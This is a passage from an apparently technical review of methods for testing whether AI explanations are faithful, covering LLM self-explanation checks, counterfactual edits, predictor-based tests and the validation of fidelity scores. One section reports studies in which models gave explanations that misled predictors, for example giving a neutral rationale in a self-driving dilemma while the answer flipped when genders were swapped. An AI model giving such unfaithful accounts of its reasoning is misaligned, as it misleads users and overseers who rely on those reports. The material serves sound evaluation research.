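Tanneru and colleagues proposed measuring agreement between explanations as an alternative. They had the models explain ten paraphrases of each question, or the same question five times with word choice made more random. For importance scores, agreement is the share of the top three words that keep their rank. If the original explanation ranks "11", "fewer" and "17" in that order and a new one ranks "11", "17" and "fewer", the agreement is 1/3. For chains of thought, a separate model judges whether each step has an equivalent in the other explanation.

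They report that explanations with higher agreement tend to be more faithful, but the evidence is weak. They compared averages for whole datasets, which gives only five data points, and for chains of thought one of the five did not fit the trend. Their faithfulness test for importance scores also resembles the agreement measure, because it replaces the important words with synonyms and checks whether the synonyms get the same ranks in a new explanation. A model that always named the first three words of the question would pass this test and have perfect agreement across repeated runs, whatever its answer depended on.

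Disagreement between explanations doesn't prove unfaithfulness either. When the toy lender approves an applicant with all three features, one explanation might cite x1 and the next might cite x2 and x3 together. Both would be right, because x1 alone is enough for approval, and so are x2 and x3 together.

### Removing the words the model names

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested explanations against behaviour. Their self-consistency check only requires sending text to the model and reading its replies. Suppose the model has classified this film review as positive: "The plot was thin, but the acting was superb." The check then has three steps:

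1. The program asks the model to list the words without which nobody could determine the review's sentiment. The model names "superb".
2. The program replaces that word with a marker, which gives "The plot was thin, but the acting was REDACTED."
3. In a new session, the program asks for the sentiment of the redacted review and offers the answers "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown".

The explanation passes if the model answers "unknown". If the model still answers "positive", the named word wasn't necessary for that answer. An answer of "negative" also fails, even though removing "superb" changed the result, because the model could still determine a sentiment. The check therefore tests whether the words are necessary for any classification, which is a stronger claim than that they decided this one. It uses a new session because a model that can see the earlier conversation might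 give the answer that conversation suggests.

An explanation can also pass for the wrong reason. A model that named every word in the review would always pass, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this when they let models do the redacting. The marker could also prompt the model to answer "unknown" whichever word is missing. A program could control for this by redacting the same number of randomly chosen words and comparing the results.

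Madsen and colleagues applied such checks to Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on four tasks. The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. For example, the largest Llama 2 model's lists of important words passed on only two of the tasks. Checking an individual explanation is therefore more reliable than relying on the model's record on one task. The researchers also point out that a failure is weaker evidence about the model than a pass, because a different prompt might have produced a better explanation.

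### Edits that change the answer

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that would have led to a different answer. In one of Madsen and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 judged a job applicant unsuitable for a senior software position. The researchers asked it to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would answer yes, and it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. In a new session, it approved the edited résumé, so the edit was valid, meaning that it changed the model's answer. Testing validity takes a single query.

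*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that models sometimes struggled to produce counterfactuals, and that their predictions often disagreed with the counterfactuals they did produce. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that each counterfactual needs its own validity check.

*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) made that check part of the explanation method. The researchers sample many varied candidate edits and keep those that change the model's answer. They also give a formula for estimating how many attempts a valid explanation will take. In their experiments, which covered three classification tasks and models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP. Self-explanations that picked out parts of the input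 matched human judgement fairly well but did not fully follow the model's decisions. Randl and colleagues describe them as the model's guess at an explanation, based on its training data.

The number of attempts needed depends heavily on how often the edits work. If each edit has an independent 40% chance of being valid, six attempts give a 95% chance of at least one valid edit. If the chance is only 10%, reaching 95% takes 29 attempts. Repeated attempts also risk false passes when the model's answers vary at random. If a useless edit changes the answer 5% of the time by chance, 20 useless edits have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Asking the model about the chosen edit several more times would expose most false passes.

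Newer results suggest that larger models produce valid edits more often. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between a model's size and the share of its edits that changed its answer was 0.87, and that share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

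They also tried asking the model to identify the key reasons for its answer before it edited the text. The resulting edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked as evidence, but they changed the model's answer less often. A person comparing the two kinds of edit might well prefer these, even though they describe the model less accurately.

### Finding the smallest change

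A valid edit can still be uninformative. If a lender refuses someone who earns $30,000, raising the income to $10 million will probably change the decision, but only the smallest valid edit would show how much income the applicant needs.

In ordinary text, there are too many possible edits to find the smallest one. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using three prediction tasks with only two to four features each. For example, the model had to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs per task, so the researchers could ask about every one and locate the nearest input with a different answer. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, first asking for any edit that would change the answer and then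 for the smallest one:

| | Any edit | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid edits, income task | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Edits that were exactly the smallest valid one, all tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When the models were free to choose their edits, they usually changed far too much. For 46% of the houses that o3 had to edit to exceed a price of $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. All of o3's edits were valid, so checking only validity would have given it a perfect score. When the models had to find the smallest edit, they usually changed too little to change their answer. A clinician who relied on such an edit might expect a small drop in blood pressure to change the model's prediction when it would not.

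Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. Random variation in the answers didn't explain it, because 91.4% of one model's invalid edits remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty in measuring distance didn't explain it either, since o3 picked the closest of four inputs every time in a separate test. None of the 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning contained an attempt to predict its own answer to an edited input. Instructing the model to make this prediction raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

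A program can do some of this work for the model. If a valid edit increases a house's area from 2,000 to 10,000 square feet, the program can test the midpoint and keep halving the range in which the model's answer changes. With areas in steps of 500 square feet, this takes four queries, provided the answer changes only once in that range. The search finds the threshold for area, but adding a bathroom might still be a smaller edit.

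### Whether explanations help an observer predict the model

Most self-explanations give reasons instead of proposing an edit, so they need a more general test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. One older test adds a misleading hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checks whether the model mentions it. In an online summary, Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that such hints rarely mislead the latest models, and that Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

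In the new test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. Another language model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and predicts how the first model will answer a related question. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

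A value of 1 means the explanations make predictions perfect, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they make predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. In six of the datasets, the two questions in a pair describe real or realistic cases that differ in at most two features. Five predictors judged 18 models, including these:

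| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest models did worst, but above a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. Giving two models more time to reason made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users helped more than the much longer chains of thought.

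The normalised gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations.

The gain also depends on the predictor. Accuracy rose by about 11 to 12 percentage points for the three weaker predictors and by about 5 for the two stronger ones. Without an explanation, all five too often predicted that the answer would change when it didn't. Qwen 3 32B made this mistake in 38.8% of cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced that to 20.4%. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting this tendency, which an explanation could do without being specific to the model that wrote it.

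### Explanations from a different model

To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If any plausible explanation were equally helpful, the swap would make no difference. They used the three strongest models they had tested from each family:

| Family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
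|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations were better in every family, and all the differences were statistically significant but small. Another model's explanation gave the predictors 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the gain did not depend on which model wrote the explanation.

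In one case where the source of the explanation did matter, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had joined recently, while Sonnet's emphasised her low pay and junior position given her age and education. In the related question, she had more education and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they had that model's explanation, and were wrong when they had the other model's.

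Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. Access to a private chain of thought can't be the whole reason, because Gemma 3 models don't produce one and still had an advantage, and GPT-5.2 had an advantage of 8.9 percentage points with its reasoning switched off. One possible explanation is introspection, meaning that the model can access how it reached a particular answer. In their summary, Mayne and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that models learn facts about their own behaviour during training.

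The advantage might not require self-knowledge. A model trained on texts that link short employment to resignations could mention short employment in its explanation and also rely on it in its next answer. The explanation would help predictors because the same general belief influenced both the explanation and the answer. It would be useful for predicting the model's answers to ordinary questions, but less reliable where the model's behaviour departs from its general beliefs.

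### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading, or a case of "egregious unfaithfulness" in their summary, if all five predictors wrongly predict the model's answer to the related question after reading it. The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. These figures may include cases where the explanation did not cause the error, because the predictors might also have been wrong without it, or the model's answer might have varied at random.

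In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car could continue into a barrier, killing four men inside, or swerve and kill four women on a crossing. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after giving a similar explanation. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned over $50,000 and gave her occupation as the main reason. It reversed the prediction for a black, divorced manager who was otherwise identical. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

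These patterns were not typical. On the income task, changes in education made highly misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the unfaithfulness they found reflects the models' difficulty describing complicated criteria, not an attempt to hide bias. Their questions gave the models no clear incentive to misreport, so the results may not apply where such an incentive exists.

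A reader would want to recognise a misleading explanation before relying on it. The most direct candidate is again stated confidence, which Mayne and colleagues collected with every explanation as HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW:

| Stated confidence | Share of predictions | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH | 40% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 37% |
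| MEDIUM | 58% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 32% |
| LOW | 2% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 11% |

This is an improvement on the near-constant 100% of 2023, since explanations with higher stated confidence helped predictors more. But the prompt did not specify whether the confidence was about the answer or the explanation. Stated confidence was a poor guide to the answers, which were correct 57% of the time at HIGH and 68% at LOW. Its relation to how much explanations helped also varied between models. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 17 percentage points at HIGH and 9 at MEDIUM, while for Qwen 3 8B they raised it by 9 at HIGH and 12 at MEDIUM.

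Filtering explanations by stated confidence would achieve little. A predictor with an explanation was wrong about one time in five whether the stated confidence was HIGH or MEDIUM. Explanations marked LOW were clearly worse, but withholding all of them would only raise overall accuracy from 78.7% to 79.0%. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether confidence was lower in the highly misleading cases. The length of a model's reasoning was no better a signal. Its correlation with how much an explanation helped was between −0.06 and −0.02 for the eight proprietary models.

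A more promising option is to run the prediction test on the explanation before showing it to anyone. The program would pick several related inputs, have a predictor use the explanation to guess the model's answers, and compare the guesses with the real ones. In the self-driving dilemma, swapping the genders would have exposed the problem. But testing a few inputs provides only weak assurance. If the predictor makes ten guesses and all are right, the true error rate on such inputs could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

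The program also needs realistic inputs to test. Mayne and colleagues could take most of theirs from existing datasets, but a user who asks a single question has no dataset to draw from. When they used an earlier method in which a language model generates the variations, one variation described a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. The model's answer about her would be a poor test of an explanation meant for real patients.

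## Testing whether a reported fidelity score tracks explanation quality

A fidelity score can help a user decide which explanations to accept only if bad explanations tend to get lower scores than good ones. To find out whether they do, a developer needs some explanations whose errors can be measured in another way. The test has six steps:

1. Name the error that the score should detect.
2. Measure that error with a reference that the score did not use.
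3. Calculate how closely the scores follow the errors.
4. Compare the results with those for random scores and random explanations.
5. Repeat the test for each group of people or inputs that matters.
6. Repeat it whenever someone has used the score to choose or train explanations.

The developer runs this test on a sample, so the reference can take far more computation than the method could spend on every explanation.

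### Choosing a reference

The right reference depends on the error:

| What the score should detect | Possible reference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computation error | Exact Shapley values for a model with few features | Misses fit error and target mismatch |
| Fit error | A transparent model, such as a small decision tree | Simpler than the models that people need explained |
| A feature that the explanation wrongly omits | A shortcut planted in the training data | The model may not have learned it |
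| False statements in a written explanation | Statements already known to be true or false | A statement can be true of the text but not of the model |

Exact Shapley values for ten features require only 1,024 model outputs. Comparing a sampled explanation with these values can show whether its sampling interval is wide when the explanation is far from exact.

A "white box check", as Lago and colleagues call it, compares explanations with the known reasoning of a transparent model. The comparison is fair only if the reference measures the same thing as the explanation. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, used the weights of a logistic regression as the correct ranking of its features, and counted how many of an explanation's top five features were also in the model's top five. But a large weight doesn't always mean a large contribution. In the model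 3a + 2b, with a = 1, b = 4 and a baseline of zero, a contributes 3 and b contributes 8. SHAP correctly ranks b first, while the weights rank a first. This reference therefore favours methods that return gradients, which follow the weights, and penalises SHAP even when it measures contributions correctly.

A developer might plant a shortcut by adding a small mark to every training photograph of one class. The developer then has to remove the mark from some test images and confirm that the predictions change. If the model ignored the mark, a faithful explanation would leave it out, and the test would wrongly count that as an error.

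A feature can also look irrelevant in the data even though the model uses it. If one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the same noise, a good model will subtract the second reading from the first. The second sensor alone provides no information about the signal, but the model depends on it, so a faithful explanation should include it.

The reference must also be independent of the score. The references for CXPlain and Selective Explanations were too closely related to the methods they tested, while Dingeto's second reconstructor for natural language autoencoders was a more independent reference.

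Human ratings are also independent, but they may measure an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. A score that predicts them well may therefore track only plausibility. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) separates machine-side metrics, which compare an explainer with the model, from human-side metrics, which involve people.

### A worked example with ten explanations

The scores and errors in this example are invented. Each error is the explanation's distance from a reference, so lower is better:

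| Explanation | Reported score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| E | 0.88 | 0.3 |
| F | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| G | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| I | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| J | 0.50 | 2.0 |

Rank correlation measures whether the scores put the explanations in the right order. Rank them by score, highest first, and by error, smallest first, and let d be the difference between an explanation's two ranks. Then

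rank correlation = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n · (n² − 1))

Here n is 10 and the squared differences add up to 38, so the correlation is 0.77. Explanation D, which is fourth by score and ninth by error, accounts for 25 of the 38.

The AUC, or AUROC, measures how well the score separates good explanations from bad ones. If an error above 1 counts as bad, D, I and J are bad and the other seven are good. That makes 21 pairs of one good and one bad explanation. The good one has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.81.

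To measure error against coverage, keep the explanations with the highest scores and average their errors:

| Share kept | Mean error, reported score | Mean error, perfect ranking | Expected mean error, random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Withholding the three lowest-scoring explanations helps, but withholding two more does not. The second cut removes F and G, which are fairly good, and keeps D, so one in five of the remaining explanations is seriously wrong. The rank correlation and the AUC both seem reasonably good and don't reflect this problem. Error against coverage is therefore the most informative of the three measures for a score that will decide which explanations people see.

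Ten explanations are also too few for this test. A random score would reach an AUC of at least 0.81 about 9% of the time, and an approximate 95% interval for the rank correlation is 0.3 to 0.9. With 200 explanations and the same correlation, the interval would be about 0.70 to 0.82.

### Random explanations that score well

Comparing the reported score with the random score in the table shows whether the reported score ranks explanations better than chance. A separate test is to score explanations that name features at random. If these get high scores, something other than explanation quality is raising the score.

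Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, found this problem in a study of neural networks that detect security vulnerabilities in code. For detectors that represent code as a graph, each explanation names the most important nodes. They scored it in two ways, where f is the predicted probability that the code is vulnerable:

fidelity+ = average of [ f(code) − f(code without the named nodes) ]

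fidelity− = average of [ 1 − ( f(code) − f(only the named nodes) ) ]

Higher scores are supposed to be better for both fidelity− and fidelity+. On code from real projects, randomly chosen nodes scored high on fidelity− but low on fidelity+. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the detector's predictions barely changing whichever nodes they removed. If a detector outputs 0.9 for everything, every explanation has a perfect fidelity− of 1 and a fidelity+ of 0. Cheng and colleagues mostly relied on fidelity+ after that.

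Random explanations also help in interpreting a low score. For detectors that read code as a sequence of tokens, Cheng and colleagues removed the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in the predicted probability. These are the results for seven tokens and a detector called SySeVR. The last column gives the share of tokens in the lines that programmers later changed to fix the vulnerability that the explanation managed to name:

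| Explanation | Fidelity, standard test cases | Fidelity, real projects | Share of fixed lines named, real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

LIME's score of 0.22 is far above the 0.01 for random tokens, though it may look poor on its own. But LIME was no better than chance at identifying the lines that needed fixing, even though a result as high as 0.28 was possible.

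Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity alone is not enough to evaluate these methods. That is true for a programmer trying to find the vulnerability, but it doesn't show that fidelity fails to track faithfulness. When the researchers repaired vulnerable code by hand, the detectors still classified much of it as vulnerable, so they were probably relying on something other than the vulnerability. A faithful explanation of such a detector would identify the lines it relied on, even if the vulnerability was elsewhere.

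A random baseline needs to remove as much of the input as the explanations do. In the test cases above, the score for random tokens rose from 0.02 to 0.13 as the number removed went from one to seven. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) removes the same number of tokens for every type of explanation and matches the random baseline to the average number.

Beating random explanations on average is still a low standard, because it doesn't make the score for a single explanation reliable. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares the order in which explanations rank features with how sensitive the model is to each one. The average rank correlations were between 0.29 and 0.71, against about 0 for random attributions. On wine-quality data, which has eleven features, the averages were 0.29 and 0.31. The correlation for a random ordering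 of eleven features has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a typical explanation for the wine data would be hard to tell from a random one.

### Removing features from a saturated model

A model is saturated when its output is so close to a limit that moderate changes to the input barely change it. Saturation can make an ablation score, which measures how much the output changes when features are removed, useless for comparing explanations.

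Suppose three features contribute 6, 4 and 2 to a classifier's log-odds, for a total of 12. Removing the most important feature lowers the predicted probability from 0.99999 to 0.998, and removing the least important one leaves it above 0.9999. Both changes round to zero at two decimal places. In log-odds, they are 6 and 2, so the developer can avoid the problem here by measuring the change in log-odds rather than probability.

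Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, met a related difficulty. They audited SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. Their fidelity score replaces the top k features with their average values and calculates

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k features)| / |f(x)|

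leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The paper describes a score near 1 as a sign that removing the features noticeably changes the prediction. The formula gives the opposite. If the prediction stays at 0.9, the score is 1, and if it falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.11.

The published results fit the formula rather than the description, because the scores mostly fall as more features are removed. For LIME's explanations of the neural network, the score was 0.984 after removing three features and 0.734 after removing 82. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret the 0.984 as showing that LIME's top three features are important, but by the formula, removing them changed the prediction by only 1.6%, compared with 16.1% for SHAP's top three.

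The mistake changes which method scores higher. The framework averages fidelity with a stability score into a "Trust Score", which was 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP on this network. If we reverse the fidelity score so that larger changes count as better, the Trust Scores become 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP. A developer who used the published version to choose explanations would favor ones that name unimportant features.

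For another model, built with XGBoost, SHAP and LIME both had a fidelity of about 0.620 whether the audit removed 3 features or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to an overconfident model and conclude that the score no longer separates good explanations from bad ones. They may be right, but the result would be the same if the top three features accounted for the whole effect and both methods had found them. Removing three random features would help settle this. If the prediction changed just as much, the score would be uninformative, and if it hardly changed, both methods would have ranked the features well.

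### Differences between groups

An average score can hide a group of people whose explanations are much worse. Subhash and colleagues call equal quality across groups "homogeneity". A score for a single explanation can't show whether quality differs between groups, so the developer has to compare groups during validation.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, made this comparison for four prediction tasks. They measured fidelity as the share of cases in which the explanation and the model gave the same decision. Average fidelity was above 84% throughout, but LIME's explanations of neural networks had these gaps, in percentage points:

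| Prediction | Groups compared | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The group with the worst explanations isn't always the smaller one. In the income data, the two groups differed by 20.6 points, and the worse-served group was 6.9 points below the overall average. These figures imply that the worse-served group made up about two-thirds of the people, so a test limited to minorities would have missed the problem.

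LIME's gaps were much smaller for logistic regression, at most 2.4 points, probably because a weighted sum fits such a model well. SHAP's gaps were zero when it used all the features, but only because its attributions always add up to the model's output for the explained input. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to a subset of the features.

Explanations can also hide discrimination when fidelity is the same for two groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. The explanation disagrees with the model for 5% of each group, predicting refusal for those men and approval for those women. Fidelity is 95% for both groups, but the explanation's approval rates are 55% and 45%, so an auditor would see a gap of 10 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the two gaps always differ by the difference between the groups' average signed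 errors, which here are −5 points for men and +5 for women. The subgroup test should therefore report signed errors as well as rates of agreement.

Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods on data about credit, school performance and reoffending. In one test, they added noise to all features outside an explanation's top five and measured how much the prediction changed. The change differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of data, model and method. When they used the logistic regression weights as the reference instead, the difference was significant in 2 of 18 combinations. If there were no real differences, we would expect about two significant results in the first test and one in the second. The counts don't measure how large the differences were, and the combinations aren't independent evidence because they shared data and models.

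Saturation could also create or hide a gap in fidelity scores between groups. If the model is extremely confident about one group, noise will barely change its predictions for that group, however bad the explanations are. Scoring random explanations separately for each group would show how much of any gap comes from the model rather than the explanations.

### Testing again after optimization

A validation result describes explanations that nobody chose for their scores. Suppose the developer in the worked example now adjusts the explainer to improve its weakest scores, for instance by narrowing the neighbourhood. The scores of H, I and J rise to 0.96, 0.97 and 0.99, while all the errors stay the same:

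| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mean error, 100% kept | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean error, 70% kept | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Mean error, 50% kept | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The average score has improved, but filtering by score now gives worse explanations than showing all of them. Only a new comparison with the reference would reveal this, and only if the reference played no part in the adjustment. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites DeepFaith, which trains an explainer on ten combined faithfulness metrics. A high score on those metrics would be weak evidence that its explanations are faithful, so the explainer needs testing against something else.

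The explained model may have changed too, and a model can be built to mislead explanation methods. An outside auditor who can't query the model may have trouble detecting either. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) illustrates that checking an explanation that applies only near one input requires other data points close to that input. If each explanation covers 0.01% of the population, an auditor with 1,000 records will have an average of 0.1 records for checking each explanation.

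### Whether every reference is only another proxy

Critics can object that the reference used in this procedure is itself a measure of faithfulness, so it needs validating against another reference, which needs validating in turn, and so on without end.

The objection is more serious because established measures disagree. Shanklin and colleagues show that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how much the output falls when only the named features remain, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when those features are removed, so a large fall is good. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the output when the input is altered.

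A variant of the toy model, 10·x1 + 12·x2·x3, produces such a conflict. The output for (1,1,1) is 22, and each explanation may name only one feature:

| Feature named | Fall when only it remains | Fall when it is removed |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 12 | 10 |
| x2 | 22 | 12 |

The explanation that names x1 scores better on sufficiency, but the one that names x2 scores better on comprehensiveness. Both scores are exact, so more accurate measurement would not resolve the disagreement.

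Shanklin and colleagues respond that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. Measuring it requires choosing which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good result for each and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can justify some of these choices. For example, US lenders that refuse an application must send a notice stating the principal reasons. The researchers examined a bank's proposal to select those reasons using a version of Shapley values and found that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open. A purpose can therefore narrow the range of acceptable references but may still leave more than one.

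*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows why specifying the question matters. It proves that complete and linear attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at yes-or-no questions about the model, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output. A method is complete if its attributions have the correct total, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each. The theorem assumes that the range of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

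Two models with a single feature show how this can happen. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A outputs 10x. Model B rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 12 at x = 0.8, then falls with slope −10, reaching 10 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 10 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 10 in both models. But increasing x slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. If we answer "it rises" with probability p whenever the attribution is 10, we are right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. Our average accuracy over the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as if we tossed a coin.

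The problem extends to models with many features because SHAP and integrated gradients are both linear. The difference between B and A starts and ends at 0, and both methods give it an attribution of 0. Adding this difference to one feature of a larger model changes the model's behaviour near the input but leaves every attribution the same, so no check on the attributions alone could detect the change.

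The theorem shows that these methods can fail in this way, but not that they usually do. Someone who knows that the output never falls as x increases can rule out model B, which makes the attribution informative. The attribution of 10 also correctly measures how much the output changes between the baseline and the input. However, Bilodeau and colleagues report experiments in which the same limitation affected neural networks on real data.

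*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also suggests a solution, which is to define a concrete task and query the model directly. At x = 1.01, model A returns 10.1 and model B returns 9.9, which shows whether that increase in x raises each model's output. The paper reports that simple repeated querying like this can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the work for offering only negative results, which overlooks this positive one. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features, because attributions to individual features can't represent even some simple functions of correlated features. Groups would help with the product x2·x3 in the toy model, but not with model B, where a single feature causes the problem.

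A developer can answer the regress objection by querying the model directly when the question is about its output on stated inputs. To learn whether the model would approve the same applicant with $5,000 more income, the developer can submit that application and observe the decision itself, without relying on a proxy. The developer can therefore validate a score with many narrow questions. For each explanation in a sample, the program could pick two features, remove each in turn, and check whether the explanation correctly indicated which removal would lower the output more. If explanations with higher scores are right more often, the score tracks quality for this kind of question.

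Broad questions are harder to settle this way because the number of queries grows quickly with the number of features. Testing every combination of ten values for each of five features takes 100,000 queries, and with ten features it takes 10 billion. The objection also still applies to claims about what an activation represents or what a model is planning, because no single output shows whether such a claim is true.
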